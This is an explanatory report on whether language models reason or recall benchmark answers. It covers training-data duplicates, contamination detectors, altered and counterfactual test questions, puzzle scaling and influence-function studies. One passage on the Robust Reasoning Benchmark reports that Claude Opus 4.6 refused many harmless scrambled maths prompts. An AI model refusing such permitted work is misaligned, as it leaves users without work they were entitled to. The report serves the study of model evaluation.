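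On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with the seen exercises, as expected if the model was recalling them. Semantic duplicates helped with both seen and unseen exercises. They also raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP exercises, so the generalisation here was not shallow. One possible reason is that the semantic duplicates, which were new solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 with a comment above each line, were good material for learning Python in general.

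HumanEval was also the best of the three controls. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score about 24%, so the test might be too hard to show an improvement in detective work. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The flat scores on these two controls are therefore weak evidence that the gains were narrow, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge.

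### A realistic dose

Developers wouldn't use a training set made up entirely of duplicates, so the researchers also tested a smaller proportion. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP exercise, about 40% were semantic duplicates of it. That is 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or about 4 duplicates of each exercise per 10,000 training examples.

They applied this rate to MuSR by training three base models separately on each of three versions of a 10,000-example dataset, for ten passes each. The first version contained only ordinary examples. The second replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries, and the third used exact copies instead of semantic duplicates. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after the tenth pass.

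| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Recall looks different. After training on exact copies, the two Qwen models scored 99.2% and 100% on the seen mysteries, far above their scores on the unseen ones.

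The Olmo result is the least secure. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the model trained without duplicates scored barely above that. After the fifth pass, its accuracy was 57.4% and duplicates still made no difference. Its accuracy then fell, which accounts for part of the final gap.

The duplication rate is also realistic only in a limited sense. Four copies per 10,000 training examples is the estimated rate for each item, but the experiment duplicated 125 items at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR mystery. The estimate comes from simple Python exercises, which are plentiful in training data, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR items. The experiment shows what would happen if murder mysteries of this kind were as common in the data as those exercises.

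### Between recitation and broad reasoning

A model can't recite the answer to a mystery it has never seen, or adapt the answer from a duplicate if the training data contain none. So the gain on unseen MuSR items must come from something the mysteries share.

All the stories come from the same generator, whose fact trees have branches for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious behaviour. A model could learn to check each suspect against that list. It could also learn what sort of red herring the generator tends to produce, or just how to set out an answer. Checking the list would count as reasoning under this report's definition, since it reaches an answer through intermediate results and works on new stories. But it would be a narrow procedure and would help little with a mystery in which the culprit's motive never appears and the solution depends on a train timetable.

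Such a model would have learned more than the answer to the baker's question, 33. It could handle any number of trays and rolls, but might fail when a question about train fares required the same arithmetic. A benchmark made up only of bakery questions would not distinguish it from a model that could do the arithmetic in both settings.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore describe benchmark gains as confounded. A higher score may reflect broader ability, more practice on a particular kind of test item, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. They regard the gains as partly shallow but not illusory, and warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models. Song, Yan and colleagues also argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) that scores mix exam skill with wider ability, though their test used only 100 questions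 from one benchmark.

None of these studies measured how much of an existing model's score comes from natural duplicates, which would require training the model again without them. The search found many duplicates of programming problems but none of the murder mysteries, which showed the clearest effect on unseen items. MBPP is the only benchmark with both kinds of evidence, and it gives little support to the recall explanation. Every exercise had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, but the model got only 46.4% right before the extra training, so having a duplicate in the data is evidently not enough for a model to solve the problem.

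It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to other models. The researchers searched one open collection, and the largest model they trained had 9 billion parameters. Outsiders can't check the bigger, private collections behind leading models, but the researchers plausibly expect those collections to contain more semantic duplicates, partly because developers now generate rephrased training texts.

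### Why contamination is hard to detect in reasoning models

Researchers without access to the training data have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Most detectors rely on confidence, because a model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated.

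Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average score of 38.4% after training on ordinary examples alone. It scored 47.2% when the training data also included half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Some contamination detectors worked at this stage. One that measures how well the model predicts its own answers ranked a contaminated question above a clean one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

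The researchers then gave the model a short course of reinforcement learning on other questions, and the same detector's performance dropped to about 61%. With more training, it approached 50%. The model still scored an average of 7.1 points higher than the clean version, so the benefit of contamination remained. Wang and colleagues trace the detector's decline to clipping, a common rule in reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. When they removed the rule, the detector lost only about 2 points instead of 14.

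Contamination was even harder to detect when they added it to finished reasoning models. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on half the benchmark questions, with written reasoning, raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. Most detectors performed close to chance, and none averaged more than 66% on any of the four models tested. The models had also become more confident on the questions they had not seen, by a similar amount, so confidence did not distinguish those questions from the ones used in training.

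Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed the knowledge and methods in the solutions instead of memorising particular texts. If so, that would explain both why the detectors failed and why the MuSR scores rose on both halves of the test. A detector that looks for memorised text can't find contamination whose benefits extend to questions the model has never seen, so a clean result is poor evidence that contamination didn't raise a reasoning model's score. When the training data is private, researchers need questions that were written after the model was trained or that differ from anything likely to be in the data.

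## Can models solve problems that are altered or new?

Researchers can rarely be sure that a question is missing from the training data, so a simpler approach is to change a well-known question. The change can affect the question's meaning or only its wording, and the two explanations, reasoning and recall, predict opposite results.

### A pair of altered questions

Suppose a model correctly answers 33 when a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15. A researcher could then ask:

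1. "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many are left?" The meaning has changed, and the answer is now 48 − 19 = 29.
2. "Fifteen rolls went to customers this morning. The shop had opened with four full trays, a dozen on each. What remains?" Only the wording has changed, and the answer is still 33.

A model that reasons should answer 29 to the first question and 33 to the second, while a model that recalls should answer 33 to the first and may fail the second, which shares few words with the original. A model that instead answers 31 to the first question probably tried to subtract and made a mistake.

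*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied both changes to school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each model, the researchers used only questions it could already answer without writing any steps, because it is most likely to have recalled those answers. On average, the results favoured recomputation, but they differed between languages. In the table, which covers the smallest and largest models, the first figure is for no written steps and the second is for new written steps.

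| Model and language | Gave the old answer after a number changed | Answered correctly after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, English | 31% / 25% | 70% / 100% |
| 7 billion parameters, Swahili | 52% / 19% | 45% / 35% |
| 32 billion parameters, English | 32% / 20% | 81% / 99% |
| 32 billion parameters, Swahili | 37% / 22% | 83% / 92% |

The small model seemed to recall answers when it worked in Swahili without written steps. It often kept the old answer and usually failed the reworded question. But it may also have understood Swahili too poorly to follow the new wording. The figures for old answers are upper bounds, because the old answer was still correct for about 10% of the edited questions.

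A lower score on altered questions can have causes other than recall. The altered questions may be harder, or the model may not understand what has changed. The best-known early tests differ mainly in how well they account for these two possibilities.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of a task rather than the details of a question. They designed 11 of these "counterfactual" tasks and tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on them.

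In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. Someone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the ordinary procedure, because a column carries at nine instead of ten. In 35 + 48, for example, 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four, so the right column gets 4 and 1 carries to the left. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, where ordinary addition gives 83.

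To check that a model understood the new rule, the researchers also asked it which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 30 follows 28. GPT-4 got 90% of these right. The table shows its accuracy on the additions.

| GPT-4's instructions | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100.0% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
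| Think step by step, with 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9, although the procedure is the same. Bases 8 and 16 are more common than bases 9 and 11, so its accuracy depended on how familiar the base was. Wu and colleagues accept that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, but these difficulties don't explain the gap between bases 8 and 9.

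GPT-4's familiarity with base 10 might mean that it had stored the sums. A model could easily store every sum of two two-digit numbers in base 10, because there are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs. Four-digit numbers are a better test, because they form 81 million pairs. Working step by step, GPT-4 added these correctly 83.4% of the time in base 10 and 14.6% of the time in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower fall in base 10 accuracy, as the numbers get longer, to memorisation. A procedure that works well only in base 10 seems a better explanation, because GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen more than a small fraction of the 81 million sums.

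The last row of the table is also evidence against pure recall. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% on a thousand other sums, whose answers the examples couldn't have contained. GPT-4 must have had some procedure for addition that it could adapt to another base, though it often failed to do so without examples.

GPT-4 judged whether four-move chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy. When the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it answered every question about the new starting positions correctly. The drop was smaller in a logic task with premises rewritten to contradict common sense, from 98.8% to 82.7%.

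Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that were good at the usual version of a task tended to be better at the altered one. The results are evidence against the models using fully general procedures, but the models could still be using procedures that work best under familiar conditions.

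### Ciphers and likely answers

A cipher that shifts every letter forward by the same number of places shows this contrast even more clearly. With a shift of 2, "bread" becomes "dtgcf", and the reader recovers it by moving each letter back two places. All 25 shifts work the same way, but some are much more common on the web. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide text.

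McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a shift cipher, testing each possible shift. It was right 82% of the time with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Its accuracy was below 3% for every shift except 1, 3 and 13. Some of its wrong answers were fluent sentences with a different meaning. For example, it gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for a message that actually read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

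GPT-4 is unlikely to have recalled the decoded sentences, since ordinary sentences rarely appear on the web in cipher. A simple explanation for its success with a shift of 3 is that it had memorized the 26 letter pairs and applied them one letter at a time. This method works on new sentences, so it counts as reasoning, but it relies on recall for each letter, and the same pairs don't work for a shift of 2. GPT-4 could also have decoded a shift of 2 by undoing a shift of 1 twice, but its accuracy was only 2%, so it evidently didn't.

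Sorting gave a similar result. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. The researchers estimate that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common on the web. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. This suggests that reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

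McCoy and colleagues also varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded one simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely series of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. This difference doesn't by itself show recall, because a model could produce it without having stored the sentences. It could decode part of the message and fill the gaps with likely words, as a person does when reading a smudged postcard.

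OpenAI later released o1, a model optimised for reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of these tests. Training for reasoning reduced the effect of familiarity but did not remove it. On all four tasks in one comparison, including the ciphers, o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text.

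### New numbers in school mathematics

Secret codes and base 9 are unusual, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes to a standard benchmark called GSM8K. It is a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the test questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each.

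They also changed the number of steps. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. In a longer version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the call costs $18.

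The table shows average accuracy for four of the 25 models. The last column is for questions with an added detail that doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added steps | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
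| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had trained on the original questions. They also claim that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

The drop after two added steps is poor evidence for that claim, because longer questions are harder for people too. The drop after a simple change of names and numbers would be better evidence, but for many models it is small. A hundred questions also make a short test. By the usual formula for a percentage, the standard error is

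√(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.034

so a model that can solve 87% of such questions could easily score 84% or 90% on a particular hundred. The 50 versions of each question don't solve this problem, since a model that finds one version hard will often find the others hard as well.

### A second look at the numbers

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the open models with a method designed for this situation. For each model, they fitted an equation for the probability p of a correct answer:

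log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × variant + u

Here "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate adjustment for each of the 100 templates, because some are harder than others. If b is reliably below zero, the model does worse on new versions of the same questions. To check how reliable b was, the researchers refitted the equation to 2,000 random sets of templates for each model.

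The change was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. In five of these eight, it was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, such as one that asked for a short computer program instead of written steps.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. They measured this by adding the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The original baker's question scores log 4 + log 12 + log 15 ≈ 2.9, while a version with 7 trays of 36 rolls and 58 sold scores about 4.2. When they added this measure to the equation, half of the remaining significant changes were no longer significant.

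This doesn't rule out recall. Small numbers are easier to calculate with, but they also appear more often in training data, so a model that had stored many small sums would do worse with large numbers too. And an effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under a different test, though they doubt that more statistics would add much.

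Judging by the test with changed names and numbers, some small models from 2024 probably relied on familiar versions of the questions. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, so the test gives no reason to think that it relied on them too.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant details had a much larger effect, and no plausible statistical correction would remove it. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

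Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contain similar questions in which the extra number has to be subtracted. They also gave models eight worked examples of the same question with other numbers and no irrelevant detail. This didn't help Llama3-8B, although some weaker models improved a lot.

The kiwi answers are evidence of careless reasoning rather than recall of an old answer. The models worked out 88, subtracted 5 and added the rest without arithmetic errors. They shouldn't have subtracted the 5, but may have done so because school questions rarely include unnecessary numbers. A pupil in the habit of using every number would make the same mistake.

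Some of the other details are also less obviously irrelevant. One question asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins, and adds that the buyers want to give a few of each away. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it.

### How newer models do

Later work on the same 100 questions shows that this weakness has shrunk in stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) varied the strength of several kinds of change, including paraphrases, new formatting and irrelevant text. Stronger models mostly handled the changes in format and wording, and only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when irrelevant text was added.

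Models still have trouble with deeper changes. *GSM-SEM* (2026) went beyond swapping names and numbers in school mathematics questions and changed their content. All 14 models tested, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored significantly lower than on the original benchmark. Drops were largest when the researchers combined these changes with others. A statistically significant drop can still be small, and changing a question's content can make it harder. The results therefore show that familiar questions remain easier for models, but they don't show that the models recalled the answers.

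In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, in 13 ways. They left the mathematics unchanged to try to keep its difficulty constant. In some versions they reversed the order of the words or wrote the text back and forth across a grid, and in others they mixed two problems word by word. They told the models how to undo each change.

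GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the altered problems. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, and those refusals don't show whether it could solve them. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the changes, and up to 100% on some individual changes.

The good results are weaker evidence of reasoning than they look. The problems came from 2024 and 2025, and scrambling the text doesn't change their answers. A model that had stored the solutions could unscramble a problem, recognise it and recall the answer. The test shows that the leading models don't need the exact wording, but it doesn't show whether they reason or recall the answer once they have unscrambled the problem.

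Poor results are ambiguous too. Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, although the last problem was as familiar as before. The researchers attribute the drop to attention being spread over the models' own earlier reasoning. Models also write a lot more when they have to unscramble a text, so some of their failures on scrambled problems may have the same cause.

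Tests that change the rules, like those of Wu and colleagues, are better for detecting recall because the answer under the original rules becomes wrong. *MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of arithmetic, showed models examples of the new rules, and counted how often their answers matched ordinary arithmetic. Even the strongest models tested often used ordinary arithmetic, and the less capable ones kept doing so after many examples.

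*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar problem in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the questions included a rule that contradicted known facts, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper describes the models as reciting what they know instead of applying the new rule.

These failures don't necessarily mean that the models recalled individual answers. A model that is shown a different rule for multiplication but gives the ordinary product may have calculated it, using the usual general procedure instead of the new one. To tell whether the model recalled or calculated the product, researchers would also have to use numbers so large that it couldn't have stored the answer.

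### Puzzles that keep growing

Another way to test models beyond their training data is to make a puzzle larger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of discs. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. The researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked general procedures.

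Critics replied that the test itself caused part of the collapse. The models had to write out every move, and a puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 discs, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a 15-disc solution takes about 330,000 tokens, more than twice the longest output that Golikov and colleagues allowed in their tests. A model could therefore fail because its answer exceeded the limit, even if it could apply the procedure correctly. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study also had no solution, because the boat was too small for the number of people.

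Both objections are valid. Unsolvable puzzles should not count, and a list of moves that exceeds the output limit is evidence only about the limit. But the Apple team also reported failures on solvable puzzles with short solutions, which neither objection covers.

Small error rates also compound over long puzzles. Suppose a model follows the correct procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, without noticing its errors. Its chance of completing the 1,023 moves for 10 discs is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. For 15 discs, the chance is practically zero. Accuracy would therefore collapse even though the model had the right procedure. The Apple result still shows that the models of early 2025 could not carry out long procedures reliably, but it isn't good evidence that they solved the smaller puzzles by recall.

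Asking a model to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing every move, would be a fairer test of whether it knows the procedure. A few lines of code can solve the puzzle for any number of discs, so output limits would not matter. However, many textbooks contain that code and a model could recite it, so the test would need a new puzzle with an equally short solution that is not well known.

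### Problems without a published answer

The strongest way to rule out recall of an answer is to use a problem that nobody has solved, because no training text can contain the solution. But such a test rules out less than it appears to.

First, a new answer may come from an old method. In mathematics, a problem sometimes remains open because nobody has tried a known technique on it. A model that knows the technique from textbooks could apply it and solve the problem, much as it could work out how many rolls a baker has left when the numbers are unusual. This is reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model can invent a method. To tell whether it had invented one, mathematicians would have to compare the solution with earlier work and judge how much of it is new.

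A correct answer can also come from many attempts and a reliable way to check them. Take the task of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If a model proposes the right answer only once in 1,000 attempts, then the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A system can look almost perfect even if its model is nearly always wrong, as long as a program checks every attempt and keeps the correct one. Reports of solved problems are therefore hard to interpret unless they say how many attempts the model made and who or what selected the successful one.

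Finding an answer through search still takes more than luck. Random strings of words would almost never contain the answer, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has ruled out nearly all the wrong answers before the checker runs. It may have done so by reasoning or by imitating solutions to similar problems, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how a solution is checked. A program can confirm a product or a counterexample within seconds. It can also check a proof, but only if the proof and a correct statement of the problem are written in a formal language. A proof in ordinary prose needs expert readers, who can miss mistakes, so a newly announced proof is weaker evidence than one that others have verified.

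Finally, an unpublished result is not necessarily new to the model. A scientist may have described the findings in a conversation with it or supplied them as files, and the model may have drawn on that material when it proposed the same result. An obscure paper may also have solved the same problem in other terms, which would make it a semantic duplicate. Before crediting a model with a discovery, researchers need a record of what people told it, and they need to search the literature and, where possible, the training data.

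## Which training documents does a model draw on when it reasons?

A search of the training data can show that a text was there, but not that the model used it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats these as separate questions. String matching detects passages that a model has memorised, while gradient-based methods estimate how much a training text contributed to a behaviour, even if the output repeats none of its words. Gradient-based methods can therefore test whether a model draws on the same documents for questions that differ only in their numbers, as it should if it reasons.

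### An experiment that nobody can run

The direct way to measure what a document contributed is to remove it, train the model again from the beginning, and see how the answer changes. For a large model, this would take a full training run per document. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, an influence function, which estimates the effect of giving the document very slightly more weight:

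I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is the document and θ stands for all the model's weights. The parts are easiest to read from right to left:

1. L(x, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document. Its gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. Training on the document moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
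2. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks changes that the other documents would resist and enlarges changes that they would hardly affect.
3. f is the quantity of interest, here the log-probability of the model's answer. Its gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer.

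A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the answer more likely, and a negative score means the reverse.

A model with a single parameter, θ, predicts the size of a bakery order. It trains on ten orders, which average 5 rolls, and its loss is half the squared error, so the best value of θ is 5. One order was for 14 rolls. The gradient of its loss is 5 − 14 = −9, the curvature is 1, and f is the prediction, with a gradient of 1. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−9) = 9. Removing one order in ten changes that order's weight in the average loss by −1/10, so the estimated fall in the prediction is 0.9, from 5 to 4.1. Retraining on the other nine orders gives 36 / 9 = 4. The estimate is slightly off because removing a whole order is too large a change for the formula to be exact.

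For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) approximated it with a method called EK-FAC in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and covers only the feedforward layers. They estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents and compressed the gradients for their questions to fit them in memory. On a small model, scores with these extra shortcuts correlated at 0.93 with scores without them.

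The researchers also tested the influence scores by retraining a model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 highest-scoring examples. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. The scores therefore identify texts that affect accuracy in a short fine-tuning run. Repeating the test on pretraining data would have been extremely expensive.

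### Facts and calculations

In the main study, Ruis and colleagues used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, and scored every document for its influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

One factual question asked for the tallest mountain in the world. Half the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The rest were arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores apply to the whole written answer.

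The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01%. They found them for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though they also counted an answer if separate documents supplied all its steps. (The paper says that this happened twice with the smaller model, which would be 5% of 40 questions.)

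An answer can't rank high if the sample doesn't contain it, so the researchers also searched a random part of the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 sums, they found documents outside the top 500 that stated the result of a step. They found the complete answer to one sum in two documents, ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. But for the slopes and equations, they found the results of only three steps, so the lack of answers in the top ranks is weak evidence for those questions.

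A fairer comparison counts only documents known to contain an answer. For the smaller model, 35 of 73 documents with a factual answer (48%) ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 9 of 43 documents with the result of a reasoning step (21%). For the larger model, the counts were 15 of 17 (88%) and 4 of 7 (57%). These differences are in the same direction as 55% against 7.4% but much smaller, and the larger model's figures come from very few documents.

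Individual documents also tended to have less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, after an adjustment for how much information each answer contained. This fits the idea that reasoning draws a little on many documents. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a greater share of total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which doesn't fit that idea. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the result could be noise.

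### Two slopes, one procedure

One question was to find the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19). The larger model wrote that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, and calculated (19 − 62) / (95 − 94) = −43. For the points (90, 20) and (94, 64), it wrote the same steps with different numbers and got 44 / 4 = 11.

Across all 5 million documents, the influence scores for these two answers had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. A document that made −43 more likely usually also made 11 more likely. This pattern is hard to explain if the model was recalling a separate stored answer to each question.

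Some of the influential documents show how to calculate a slope. One contains a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and computes (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is that formula. Documents containing the procedure, in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

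Factual questions rarely shared documents in this way. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. A trivia page giving Everest's height was in the top 10 for 4 of the 40 factual questions, while a page of exercises on the order of operations was in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 sums.

*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that several open models did better in mathematics, science and coding when a program gave them procedures retrieved from earlier solutions. This shows that models can apply a procedure they are given, but the result does not show that they learned their own procedures from such texts.

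### Procedure or layout?

Slope questions also look alike, so Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that resemble them but need no calculation. One reads "The slope of the line is −22. What is the slope of the line?" In the smaller model, this control question's scores had an average correlation of 0.05 with those of the slope questions, compared with 0.32 among the slope questions themselves.

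The controls were less reassuring for other tasks. Twenty questions of one type form 190 pairs. For each type, the researchers found the highest correlation between one of its questions and a question that needed no reasoning, then counted the pairs whose correlation exceeded it.

| Model and task | Pairs above the highest control correlation |
|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, slopes | 138 of 190 |
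| 7 billion parameters, slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 7 billion parameters, sums | 84 of 190 |
| 35 billion parameters, equations | 34 of 190 |

They conclude that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations between the equations. The evidence for shared procedures therefore comes mostly from the slopes, and less from the sums.

Layout also affects the slope results. In the smaller model, two slope questions with the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one written solution had fewer line breaks. The controls can't separate layout from procedure, because they resemble the questions but not the worked solutions. A better control would keep the layout and change the calculation, for example by asking for the midpoint between the two points.

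Code and pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were heavily overrepresented among the influential documents for reasoning questions. But both were also overrepresented for the reasoning controls, so this finding doesn't show that models learn to reason from code.

### What the sample could have missed

The most serious objection, which Ruis and colleagues raise themselves, is that they sampled only part of the pretraining data, and the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample.

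How much the sampling matters depends on how rare the relevant documents are. Suppose the models trained on a trillion tokens, so that the sample covered 0.25% of the text. If only one document contained the answer, the sample would have a 99.75% chance of missing it. If 1,000 documents did, the sample would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. It is therefore good evidence about common texts but provides almost no evidence about unique ones.

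The researchers reply that the top documents were clearly relevant, that the results of many steps appeared in the sample but did not rank high, and that the correlations mostly disappeared for the control questions. They also doubt that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

Simple counting supports the view that the model did not recall whole answers to the slope questions. There are 90⁴, or about 66 million, ways to choose four two-digit coordinates, and few of these questions can have a published answer. But two-digit subtractions, like two-digit sums, are few enough for a model to memorize. The model could have recalled that 19 − 62 = −43 and used a procedure only to choose which numbers to subtract. Such reasoning would still depend on recall at each step.

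The method may also have missed the part of the model that handles the numbers. The scores cover only the feedforward weights, not the attention layers. Changing the numbers in a question hardly affected the correlations, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers may process the numbers. If so, the influential documents would show where the model learned to lay out the steps of a slope calculation, but not where it learned to do the calculation.

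They also ignored the effect of fine-tuning and tested only tasks that need a short, well-known method. They claim only that models can, in principle, reason by combining procedures from many documents. They accept that a model may still retrieve answers that appear often enough in its training data.

### Why 24 was easier than 23

If a model multiplies by a general procedure, we might expect it to be as accurate with 23 as with 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile. They gave it two worked examples and asked it to multiply various numbers by each number from 1 to 50. It was over 20 percentage points more accurate with 24, which is more common in The Pile, than with 23.

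They summarised such differences as a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The gap was 77.6 points for multiplication, where average accuracy was 35.9%, and 16.8 points for addition, where the model did much better. Even the less frequent numbers appeared in The Pile on the order of millions of times. The gap disappeared for converting decades to years when the prompt included eight worked examples, probably because the model only had to put a zero at the end of the number.

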